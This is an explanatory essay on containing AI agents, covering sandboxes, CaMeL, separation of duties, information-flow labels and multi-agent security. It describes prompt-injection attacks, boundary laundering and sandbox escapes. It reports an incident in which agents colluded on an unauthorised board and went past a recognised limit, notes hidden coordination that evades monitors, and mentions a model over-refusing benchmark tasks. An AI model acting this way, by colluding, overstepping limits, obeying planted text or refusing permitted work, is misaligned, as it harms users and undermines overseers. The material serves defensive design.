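One objection to strict containment is that it could concentrate power so much that it would be as dangerous as no containment. If the only safe place for a very capable AI were an isolated building owned by one company or government, containment would protect the public from the AI but not from the building's owner, who could use the AI to design weapons, dominate markets or plan a seizure of power. Sotala and Yampolskiy list such uses among the dangers of AGI.

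The objection is strongest when containment means offering a system only to chosen organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A sandboxed commercial agent is still available to anyone who can buy it, and the restrictions apply to every customer's copy.

Unrestricted AI could also concentrate power. Aguirre fears that a handful of companies would come to run much of the economy through their AI systems, and might take over governments or be taken over by them. Sytsma warns that inequality could worsen even as Agent World gets richer, if few people own the agents. A fair comparison should therefore consider how power could concentrate both with and without restrictions. Restrictions could make the problem better or worse, depending on who controls them.

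Dividing control could limit the owner's power. Aguirre suggests that chips could require signed permission from several parties, such as any three out of five. No party could then run the system alone, and two could not block the other three. But three could still conspire. Requiring all five to sign would make a conspiracy harder, but would let any one party shut the system down. Publishing everything the AI produced would expose secret deals, but would also give a manipulative AI a public audience.

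Aguirre would also support AI development by public and non-profit bodies, and prefers government control over chips to a merger between AI companies and governments. He admits that at the national level, control over chips would look much like nationalising computing. This would shift power from companies to officials, so its safety would depend on whether courts, elections and foreign governments could restrain those officials.

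Expensive rules can concentrate power in a less obvious way. Containment costs small developers a larger share of their revenue than it costs large ones, so strict requirements may drive small companies out of the market.

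## How containment can be applied to components

A developer can divide an AI system into components and contain each one separately. The whole system may then be able to read email, run code and pay bills, even though no single component can both read email and pay bills. A developer who instead sets one level of restriction for the whole system often has to choose between an agent that can do serious damage and one that can do little work.

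Containing components separately helps because a serious harm usually needs several things at once. To steal a company's files through its AI assistant, an outsider has to get instructions to the assistant, and the assistant has to be able to both open the files and send them out. If no single component allows all three, hijacking one is not enough. The second premise of the "safe but useless" argument is that restrictions remove useful effects along with dangerous ones. That could then be true of every component but false of the system as a whole.

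### Least privilege

The idea is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended giving every program and user only the privileges needed for the job, so that an error does limited damage. They also recommended splitting important privileges, as banks do with safe-deposit boxes that need two keys, so that one lost key or one dishonest employee is not enough to cause a breach.

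Least privilege is easy to apply to a program that always does the same job. The developer of a payroll program can list the files it will need before it runs. An agent gets a different request each time, and often finds out what it needs partway through. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to reply to an email with a certain file from a cloud drive. The agent may have to search the drive and open several files to find the right one, and a list of permissions written at the start could easily leave out one of these steps. In another example, a website emails the user a one-time code and asks for it on a confirmation page, so the agent has to follow an outsider's instructions to finish the job.

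A company could grant every permission the agent might ever need, but that abandons least privilege. It could ask the user about each new permission, but that leads to approval fatigue. Li and colleagues instead work out the permissions from each request:

1. A model that sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools writes a list of permissions. The list covers which tools the agent may use, how often, and where the inputs may come from.
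2. A fixed program checks every action against the list before it happens.
3. If the agent needs a permission that is missing, a separate model judges whether the request really requires it. If so, the system adds the permission and the fixed program checks the action again.

This method was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and chat tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material that agents read. With the model Qwen3-max, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 21.2% to zero, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 2.0 percentage points. The third step still depends on a model's judgement, so a cleverer attack might get through.

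Dividing the system makes least privilege easier to apply, because a component's job can stay the same even when the user's requests change. No one can predict everything an office assistant will be asked to do, but a component that copies figures from invoices into a table will need access to the invoices and the table, and not to any passwords.

### Drexler's specialised services

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a similar division for AI far more capable than people. Developers would start with a system that is very good at learning but contains as little knowledge as possible, then teach separate copies different subjects. One copy might become superhuman at proving theorems and another at designing aircraft, without either learning anything about politics. Each copy could also start every task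 from the same saved state, so that it could not accumulate information between tasks.

A specialist can solve only part of most problems, so Drexler would combine several. His main example is an engineering service:

- One component discusses the requirements with the user, in words and sketches.
- A second turns the result into a formal physical description.
- Others generate designs and test them in simulation.
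- A curator stores the best designs in a catalogue for later use.
- An explainer translates the results back for the user.

The components that talk to the user do no engineering, and the engineering components receive only physical descriptions. A design component could therefore manipulate the user only through a technical specification. The catalogue stores only designs, but it still lets the service improve with experience. Drexler conceded that in some fields it would be very hard to judge what a specialist could infer from the little it had been taught, and that safe components could combine into a risky system.

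In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) extended the idea to AI as a whole. The online forum LessWrong defines an AI service in this sense as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler argued that a large enough collection of services could do everything people want from general AI, including developing new services, so a single all-purpose agent would add nothing compelling. He also expected the services to create risks, such as making dangerous agents easier to build.

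By 2019 Drexler no longer thought a narrow task required narrow knowledge. A translation service, for example, translates better if it knows a lot about the world. His later view is closer to how developers build agents today. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested a divided system that used the same general model in every role and changed only its instructions, inputs and tools. Components like these are narrow because of access restriction, whereas Drexler's original specialists would have been narrow because of capability restriction.

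### Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, works on a folder the user selects and runs its code inside a virtual machine. The product also includes the agent loop, the program that sends the conversation to the model, receives the model's next action and has it carried out.

In the first version, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine along with the code it ran. Nothing outside could authorize an exception, so neither a hidden instruction nor a tired user could get a command to run outside the machine. But when the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude could not tell the user what was wrong. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the user's computer and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. Claude can now respond when the virtual machine crashes and help fix it. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because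 the same limits on files and network traffic still apply to the code.

The user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store, outside the virtual machine. The virtual machine receives a token with limited powers for that session, and cancelling the token does not affect the user's login. Two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms run outside it, so they would still work if the agent took full control of the operating system inside.

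Cowork can also open a folder for reading only, for reading and writing, or for reading and writing without deleting. An agent only needs to read a folder of receipts to summarise it. To add a spreadsheet to the folder, it also needs to write, but not to delete.

This design has drawbacks. Anthropic moved the programs that connect Claude to other local software, such as databases, out of the virtual machine, because some did not work inside it and updates to the machine kept breaking others. They now run like any other program the user installs, and companies must decide which ones to trust. The virtual machine also hides the agent from the security software that companies run on their employees' computers. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

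Cowork runs code separately from the model that decides what to do, but that model also reads the user's files. A file containing malicious instructions could therefore get Claude to upload the user's other files. Anthropic later added a network filter, but it does not keep such instructions from reaching the model.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is a 2025 design from Google DeepMind that separates reading from deciding. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two models. One plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted material, while the other reads that material but has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate the design with a simple job, which is to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm":

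1. The planner reads the user's request, but not the channel, and writes a short program. The program gets the messages, has the reader find Bob's address, and sends the text to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the messages and tags them as untrusted.
3. The reader finds an address and returns it in a fixed format. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record where it came from and who may see it. The planner never sees it.
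4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that examines the action, its inputs and their tags, and then allows or refuses it.

Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel telling the assistant to send out the payroll file. The message may fool the reader, but the program contains no step that sends the file, and the reader cannot add one.

The attacker could also post a false address for Bob. The program would then follow the correct steps but use the false address, which is why CaMeL needs tags. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar case where a planted instruction cannot change the subject or text of a message. The recipient's address comes from an untrusted email, but it stays tagged as untrusted, so a policy can block its use.

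Tags also protect secrets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) examines an assistant that uses private notes while answering an email. Without tags, a planted instruction makes the reader quote the notes in the reply, and the program sends it. With tags, everything the reader writes after seeing the notes counts as private, and the interpreter blocks the reply. A computer-checked proof shows that this holds however the reader behaves, as long as attackers cannot see the contents of blocked requests. But the interpreter would also block a legitimate reply based on the notes, so the assistant can no longer use them to answer the email.

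Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much the separation alone, without any policies, reduces performance. Teams of agents performed 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment, with and without CaMeL in each agent. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the planner had committed to a program before any data had been read. An ordinary agent that finds a file empty can look somewhere else, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the program already covers that case.

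On a second benchmark, adapted from AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the attacks that still succeeded exploited the handover between agents. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. For the newest models, CaMeL would therefore be useful mostly against stronger attacks than this benchmark contains. In a large public competition, adaptive attackers found some that worked against every frontier model tested.

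Policies block further tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own extension of it on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, with no attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Both systems blocked 17 tasks, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks but none of the 20 travel tasks. In another 22, the planner's program did not do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably reduce these failures. Payments are especially awkward for this kind of system. One policy in the paper forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted material, so an assistant can pay a sum that the user typed but not one that it read in a bill.

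The extension checks the planner's whole program before any of it runs. If the program would break a rule, the planner gets an explanation and tries again, so the system doesn't start a plan it would later have to stop. The extension can also enforce rules about order, such as never disconnecting a computer from the network before the security team approves. The researchers tested it on seven unsafe plans they had written. It caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, though the researchers had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL could not express them.

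CaMeL is also slow. Li and colleagues report that its runtime overhead is 12.95×, compared with 1.63× for their own system. CaMeL's overhead is far smaller than the thousandfold overheads of homomorphic encryption, but a customer waiting for an answer would notice it.

### Separation of duties

In a well-run accounts department, the employee who requests a payment is not the one who approves it. Qishuai Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applied this rule to an agent that controls a Windows computer. The system has four roles:

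- **The planner** drafts each action, for example a request to delete a certain file.
- **The policy gate**, a fixed program with 17 rules, allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person.
- **The executor** checks the approval again and carries out the action.
- **The auditor** reviews the log of actions on a schedule.

The agent cannot change the gate, its rules or the log. Each approval covers the exact contents of the file that will run, and it works only once. Jing added both conditions after tests of earlier versions. In one version, an agent could get approval for a harmless script, then replace it and run the replacement. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. Another version accepted approvals the agent had already used.

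The main test used 117 disguised dangerous commands, such as a deletion that referred to the file by another name. With no protection, 98.3% of them succeeded. A gate that checked only the text of commands reduced this to 43.6%, and the full set of roles reduced it to 30.8%. Jing then put an ordinary operating-system sandbox around the executor, which stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the roles and reduced the figure to 7.7%. The executor still needed to be contained, even with the work divided among several roles.

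The sandbox also caused all the wrongful refusals. The complete system denied 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%, and the gate had approved all six. With so few tasks, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. The main reason for the refusals was that the sandbox let the agent write only to its working folder, while the gate also let it write to the computer's temporary folder. A developer could probably avoid many of these refusals by making the gate and the sandbox allow the same folders.

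The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks on the real system, 66 gave a usable result and 5 of those (7.6%) took effect, though they were not the five that the simulation had predicted. Three deleted files in the agent's own workspace, one had an unclear result, and one escaped the sandbox and deleted a file on another drive. Jing designed both the system and the attacks and tested them on a single computer, so attackers who studied the system might do better.

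Jing also tried telling three models to get approval before doing anything dangerous. In a smaller sample of the disguised attacks, Claude Opus 5 let through 89.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. These figures count a request for approval as permission, assuming the agent would answer its own request. The models would have done better with an attentive person to ask. They were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times in only 49–71% of cases, and cost an average of $0.22 per decision. The gate needs no model and always gives the same answer to the same request under the same rules.

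### Giving up arbitrary tasks

CaMeL and the four roles are attempts to protect agents that do many kinds of work. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular applications, trading the ability to do arbitrary tasks for stronger protection. Their guiding rule is that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

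| Design | How it works | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Every request that is not on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | The chance to change course |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that do not split into separate documents |
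| Dual model | The planner passes untrusted text around without seeing it | Plans that depend on what the text says |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Steps that the program did not foresee |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that respond to the details of the request |

None of the designs protects everything. For example, an assistant may be asked to email today's calendar to the user's boss, and may fix its plan before it reads the calendar. A calendar entry planted by an attacker then cannot make the assistant email anyone else, but it can still change what the boss receives.

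Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied the designs to ten applications and judged how much usefulness each would lose. For an assistant that answers questions from a database, putting its code in a sandbox caused no loss. Preventing the model from reading the results of its queries made the assistant less useful, because the model could no longer tell whether it had enough data to answer. The safest version of a coding agent would see other people's software only as a formal list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most, so it would lose the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

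They expected an email and calendar assistant to lose very little, because a stranger's email should rarely determine what the assistant does. They made these judgements without measuring the losses. Peters-Gill and colleagues' later results suggest that planning before seeing the data can cause a large loss, though their tests covered industrial tasks, not email. The loss is probably smallest for routine work, where someone can write down the steps in advance.

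### An assistant that reads email and pays invoices

Suppose a company wants an AI assistant to read and pay the invoices in its mailbox. An email then arrives with hidden instructions to pay $50,000 to a new account and forward the last ten invoices to a stranger.

In the uncontained version, a single model has access to the mailbox, the supplier records and the company's bank account. It can pay invoices, add new suppliers, update bank details and chase up missing paperwork without help. If the hidden text fools it, it can make the payment, forward the invoices and then delete the email.

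In the fully contained version, the same model runs in a sealed environment with no network connection or credentials. A clerk copies emails into it, and it produces a list of payments and some draft replies. The model can't pay anyone, but it can still put the attacker's account on the list. A clerk who enters the list without checking it will pay the attacker, much as Alice carried out the instructions an AI gave her.

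The component-contained version borrows from all of these designs:

1. A planner sees the finance manager's instruction to pay invoices that match open orders, but no email. It writes a program, which the manager can review once and use every month.
2. A fresh copy of a reader model opens each email. It has no tools, and it can return only an order number and an amount, or report that the email contains no invoice.
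3. Ordinary software checks that the order exists, that the amounts match and that nobody has paid it yet. It takes the recipient, the bank account and the amount from the order, not from the email.
4. A payment component holds the bank login. It accepts only a one-time approval for that exact payment.
5. A separate component drafts answers to suppliers' questions. It sees only the records of the supplier concerned, and the software sends its answers only to the address on file.

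The hidden text reaches the reader, but the reader cannot return a bank account or forward an email. At worst, it reports a false order number and amount. If these match an open order, the company pays a genuine supplier the right amount too early. This arrangement would satisfy the strict policy on payments in Nikolaou and colleagues' paper, because the recipient and the amount come from the company's own records.

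| Task | Uncontained | Wholly contained | Contained by component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect invoices from the mailbox | Yes | No, a clerk supplies them | Yes |
| Extract amounts and order numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay an invoice that matches an order | Yes | Prepares the payment | Yes |
| Pay an invoice without an order | Yes | Prepares the payment | Refers it to a clerk |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | No | Refers it to a clerk |
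| Answer a supplier's question | Yes | Drafts a reply | Yes, from that supplier's records |
| Sort out a disputed delivery | Yes | Advises on the documents supplied | Refers it to a clerk |
| Worst likely result of hidden text | Stolen money and leaked email | A false entry that a clerk may pay | An early payment or a misleading reply |

The third, component-contained version handles routine invoices and refers exceptions to a clerk, so the labor it saves depends on how common the exceptions are. As an invented example, suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices a month, and each takes a clerk 6 minutes at $40 an hour. Doing them all by hand costs $48,000 a year. With the wholly contained assistant, the clerk still spends 2 minutes on each invoice. With the component-contained one, the clerk spends the full 6 minutes on the 10% that the software refers and no time on the rest. Suppose also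 that a serious fraud would cost $500,000, with a yearly chance of 5% for the uncontained version, 0.5% for the wholly contained one and 1% for the component-contained one.

| Per year | Uncontained | Wholly contained | Contained by component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's time saved | $48,000 | $32,000 | $43,200 |
| Cost of containment | $0 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Expected loss from fraud | $25,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
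| Net value | $23,000 | $27,500 | $30,200 |

Both kinds of containment are worth more than they cost in this example. Dividing the assistant costs four times as much as sealing it and leaves more risk, but it is worth more overall because it saves more of the clerk's time. If the software referred 20% of invoices instead of 10%, the divided assistant would be worth $25,400, and the company would do better with the sealed one.

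Fraudsters would also adapt. A request to change a supplier's bank details now goes to a clerk, so they would try to deceive the clerk instead. But the clerk reviews 100 cases a month instead of 1,000, so has time to telephone the supplier.

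## Whether contained components make a contained system

The invoice assistant is safer than a single agent partly because its components can pass very little to one another. Many useful systems need their components to share more. For example, an agent that researches a topic has to pass several paragraphs to the agent that writes the report, and those paragraphs may contain text written by strangers. Developers therefore need to know whether a system of secure agents is itself secure and, if it isn't, how much it would cost to secure it.

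### When data becomes an instruction

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting every agent with CaMeL does not secure a system in which one agent delegates work to others. A CaMeL planner trusts its user's request and never sees what its tools return. But when one agent calls another, the second treats the first as its user. If the first agent's request includes text from an outside document, the second agent's planner reads that text as part of its instructions.

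An office with sensible rules could make the same mistake. Suppose every clerk ignores orders in letters from strangers but follows memos from colleagues. If one clerk copies a stranger's letter into a memo, the next clerk will carry out the stranger's orders, and neither will have broken a rule.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure "boundary laundering". They demonstrated it with a working attack on three agents. They also proved that in any system of this kind with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data, that data can change which actions the system takes for at least one request. The proof requires only that users can ask for fairly ordinary combinations of steps, such as looking something up and passing the result on. It doesn't show that most requests are vulnerable, and securing each agent still helps against attacks that have to take over a particular one. An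 attack that relied on hijacking a database agent failed in all five trials.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) calls security "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the subject and concludes that blocking one step of an attack does not protect a system if another route leads to the same harm. It also points out that stopping an attack does not undo it. If a false figure has already spread to three agents' records, shutting down the agent that introduced it leaves the records wrong.

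However, interaction does not always make a system less secure, and researchers have rarely measured its effect. Yang, Xu and colleagues found 21 evaluations of attacks that could also have been tried on a single agent, but only six compared the results with those for a single agent.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired the weakness with an extension called multi-CaMeL, which splits every handover in two:

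1. The first agent writes an instruction, which must not depend on anything a tool returned.
2. It passes any material from tools separately, as named values.
3. The second agent's planner reads the instruction and writes a program that uses the values by name, without seeing them.
4. The interpreter enforces the separation and keeps each value's tags attached as it moves between agents.

In the office example, the clerk would now write "send the enclosed letter to the legal department" and seal the letter in an envelope. Outside data can still affect which planned steps happen. If the program sends a reminder whenever an invoice is overdue, a false date can trigger a reminder, but it can't add an unplanned step.

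The researchers tested five models against 949 attacks each. The repair lowered the average success rate to 0.0%, from 0.2% with each agent secured separately and 12.9% without CaMeL. Because 0.2% is only about nine successful attacks out of 4,745, the repair made little difference to the measured rate, but it matters more against an attacker who knows about the weakness and targets it. The result doesn't prove the system is immune, especially as the researchers didn't enable any policies on where data may go. An attacker might still get the system to send the wrong data while it follows the correct steps.

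The table shows the share of 112 industrial maintenance tasks that each model completed without any attacks.

| Model | No CaMeL | Each agent secured | Separate channels | Total loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 8.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 33.0 |
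| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 37.5 |

Securing the agents caused most of the loss. Separate channels added another 3.2 percentage points on average, and less than one point for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Each figure in the table has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 9 points, so the apparent gains for Fable 5 and Flash Lite may be due to chance.

Stronger models generally lost less, though not in strict order. On the benchmark adapted from AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 fell from 86.6% to 66.0% with separate channels, while GPT-4.1 fell from 78.4% to 24.7%. Fable 5 refused 52 of these tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45, it fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

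A company using GPT-4.1 would thus lose more than two-thirds of the completed work on that benchmark. It would also gain the most security, since 36.1% of attacks on the unprotected GPT-4.1 system succeeded, compared with none on GPT-5.5. The separation reduces completed work least for the models that need it least against known attacks. This is a good reason to expect the loss to shrink, but weak evidence that the separation is already worthwhile for every system.

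Some tasks failed because an agent returned slightly different data from what its parent had requested, such as readings for a nearby date. The parent had written its program in advance, so it continued without detecting the substitution. A better planner might include a check for this.

The repair also covers only tree-shaped systems, in which each agent takes instructions from one parent. Agents that share a memory or message one another freely would need further protection. Even within a tree, the current interpreter can miss indirect influence. For example, if an untrusted document determines whether the program changes a trusted value, that value may keep its trusted tag.

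### Label creep

Labelling data and restricting where it may go, known as information-flow control, can also make a system less useful. An AI model mixes everything it reads, so it is hard to tell which inputs affected a given output. The cautious solution is to give the output the strictest label of any input, but labels then spread from one step to the next and are never removed. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied this problem, called label creep, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*.

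They measure lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that either introduce a high-sensitivity label or run under one:

loss = high-sensitivity tool calls / all tool calls

An agent keeps every label it meets, including labels on data that it only passes along. Suppose a company asks its assistant to do two unrelated jobs, which take five calls:

1. Open the salary file, which is sensitive.
2. Add up the department's salaries.
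3. Enter the total in the budget.
4. Look up train times.
5. Book a train ticket.

If one agent makes the calls in this order, it picks up the label at call 1 and keeps it to the end, so all five calls count as sensitive and the loss is 5/5, or 100%. If the agent books the train first, calls 4 and 5 run before it opens the salary file, and the loss is 3/5, or 60%.

With several agents, the result also depends on how they are connected. Suppose a finance agent makes calls 1 and 2, a budget agent makes call 3 and a travel agent makes calls 4 and 5.

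| Arrangement | Calls under the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, salaries first | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 100% |
| One agent, train first | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| Three agents, with a direct link from finance to budget | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| Three agents, with the total passing through the travel agent before it books | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 100% |

In the last arrangement, the travel agent has handled the salary total. A rule against sending salary information outside the company could therefore stop the agent from buying a ticket, even though the ticket has nothing to do with salaries.

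The percentage is only a proxy for lost usefulness. It could overstate the loss, because a label doesn't block a call by itself, and a sensitive call, such as adding up the salaries, can be legitimate. It could also understate the loss, because one blocked call can ruin a whole task.

### Simulating different layouts

Gregory and colleagues simulated how labels spread through ten layouts of agents. Nine of these were a ring, a star with a coordinator in the middle, a hierarchy, five random networks and a mesh, in which every agent has a direct link to every other. The tenth was an ideal layout, with only the direct links that each task needed. Most of the experiments used 1,000 randomly generated tasks of 20 calls, in which some calls depended on the results of others. The researchers varied the order of the calls, the number of sensitive ones and the agents responsible for them.

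The simulation tracked labels and ran no language models, so it shows how far labels would spread under these rules, but not whether real agents would finish their work or resist an attack.

Longer tasks had more avoidable loss, meaning loss beyond the ideal layout's. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, the avoidable loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring. The mesh did as well as the ideal layout, because data never had to pass through an agent that didn't need it.

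Layouts with more direct links generally lost less, because direct links avoid spreading labels to agents in between. The rank correlation between loss and density, the share of possible links that exist, was as strong as −0.96, where −1 would mean that ranking the layouts by density exactly reversed their ranking by loss. The exact figure matters less than the explanation, since it comes from only nine layouts with five main agents each.

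Using more agents also reduced the loss, since each agent's separate memory limits how far a label can spread. But somebody has to monitor the links between agents, and a mesh of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so 5 agents need 10 and 20 agents need 190. A random network in which each possible link has a 30% chance of existing needs about 70% fewer links than a mesh, and in the simulation it could come close to the mesh's performance.

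Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents reduced the loss of usefulness in every layout. This requires no new links and supports the common practice of having a separate agent for banking or personnel records. But even the ideal layout lost some usefulness, so developers also need a safe way to remove labels.

### Removing labels safely

Security engineers have long allowed controlled exceptions to information-flow rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two that could help agents. Declassification lets a system release specified sensitive information, such as a department's total pay but not individual salaries. Endorsement lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, such as following the installation instructions on a software supplier's website.

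*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built around such exceptions and tests it with real models. When a rule blocks an action, the system lists permitted ways to proceed, such as getting approval for that exact action. An agent can also create a temporary copy of itself to read an untrusted web page. The system discards the copy after it returns an answer in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and an urgency level. If the company's policy accepts answers in that format as trusted, the original agent's labels don't change. The copy could still return a false ticket number, so the company has to decide which answers are safe to accept.

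On 20 multistep office scenarios, three models completed 88–90% of their attempts under this system, and no attacks succeeded. With enforcement switched off, they completed 90–92.5%, but 30–39.5% of attacks succeeded. Most of the system's usefulness came from the exceptions. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, completed 88% of tasks with the full system, 56.5% without temporary copies and 35.0% without the suggested ways to proceed.

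Kravchenko and colleagues designed both the system and these scenarios, which may have inflated the results. On a benchmark from another group, the models completed 64–77% of tasks, and again no attacks succeeded. Still, the range from 35% to 88% under equally effective protection suggests that better engineering could prevent much of the loss from label creep.

More precise tracking could reduce the number of exceptions a system needs. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method that estimates which inputs influenced an action and keeps only their labels. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and had a miss rate of 3.9% per episode. A company might accept that miss rate for meeting notes but not for medical records.

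### Components that coordinate

Dividing a system into components protects it only if the components do not cooperate to bypass the divisions. Suppose two components each wrongly approve 1% of harmful payments. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve one harmful payment in 10,000. If they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, both could approve one in 100. Components that deliberately cooperated could approve every one.

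People who worry about superintelligence go further, arguing that if several systems are all far more capable than people and would all gain by cooperating against their restrictions, it seems rash to rely on them failing to cooperate.

The July 2026 incident showed that agents can coordinate without being superintelligent. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work independently on a very hard security test. About 1,200 of them found one another through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and some began pursuing the group's aims instead of their own tasks.

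OpenAI believes the behaviour developed because it had trained models to collaborate on other tasks, and they went on collaborating where they were not supposed to. The agents also trusted one another too readily. One stopped before an action it recognised as unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted a "GO" message. This resembles boundary laundering, since the agent treated a message from another agent with no authority as an instruction. But some agents refused to take part, so even copies of the same model did not always cooperate.

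*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reproduced the start of the incident on an offline network with 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5. Half of them could not finish their task because another agent had information they needed. The agents started coordinating when their configuration merely listed a shared message board, even when a rule forbade them to use it. The experimenters recommend keeping shared services out of such sandboxes.

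*Colosseum* (2026) provides weaker evidence that agents will misuse a private channel. Researchers gave two agents a secret channel but did not tell them to collude. About 58% of the models tested gained some advantage from it, but any advantage above zero counted, and small ones could occur by chance. Other models acting as judges detected noticeable collusion in only about 11% of the models tested.

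Reading the agents' messages is therefore not a complete solution. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents could hide coordination in messages that look innocent, even to an overseer who sees all of them. A developer can instead leave them less room to coordinate:

- **Narrow messages.** An order number can carry far less hidden information than a paragraph.
- **No lasting memory.** An agent that starts each task afresh can't build on an earlier agreement, unless it can leave itself notes somewhere else.
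- **Different models.** Models from different developers are less likely to make the same mistakes.
- **Ordinary software at the critical points.** A fixed program that checks payments has no aims and cannot join a conspiracy, though it can have bugs.

Drexler's services, with their limited tasks and resources, would have several of these features. Such measures make coordination harder but don't rule it out, and they work best when components need to exchange little information. Restricting messages between research agents that need to discuss ideas would reduce their usefulness much more.

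Human institutions also have ways to discourage collusion. For example, competition authorities often reduce the penalty for the first cartel member to confess. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), researchers still lack a systematic understanding of how to adapt such methods to AI. A reduced fine appeals to a company because it wants to keep its money, but it is unclear what would motivate an AI component in the same way.

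### Pressure to remove internal boundaries

Even a well-designed boundary does nothing once somebody switches it off. Claude Code has a setting that skips permission requests, and *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists similar settings in Codex ("Full Access") and Cursor ("Run Everything"). Developers presumably offer these settings because some customers want them, but their existence doesn't show how many people use them.

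Boundaries between agents face similar pressure, because collaboration can produce better work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment prompted by the Hugging Face incident. The researchers wondered what such agents could do if people deliberately set them to work on a worthwhile problem, so they let agents collaborate on research. The experiment succeeded where the researchers' earlier tools had not. A company with similar results would be reluctant to separate its agents again, particularly if its competitors kept theirs together.

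The pressure depends on how much the boundary hinders its users. If a protection cuts the share of tasks a company's agents complete from 78% to 25%, the company will probably remove it or buy a better model, but it has little reason to do either if the share falls only from 90% to 88%. Developers can therefore relieve much of the pressure by making boundaries less intrusive, for example by having a boundary suggest a permitted alternative when it blocks an action.

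A group of research agents could share ideas freely inside one sandbox that has no credentials or live internet connection, without gaining access to anything outside it. This protects less than isolating each agent, because one hijacked agent could mislead the rest, but it limits the damage they could do together.

Serious accidents create pressure for stronger safeguards. After the July incident, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and began training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. But customers who have never had an accident may still see only the inconvenience of such measures.

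### A component that needs its own containment

Dividing a system doesn't necessarily make its most capable component safe. An engineering service might have one component that talks to customers, one that keeps records and one that produces designs beyond any human engineer's ability. The design component would do most of the valuable work and might be nearly as dangerous as an undivided system. CaMeL has a similar weakness. It protects the planner from outsiders, but if the planner had harmful aims, only the interpreter's policies would limit how its program used the tools.

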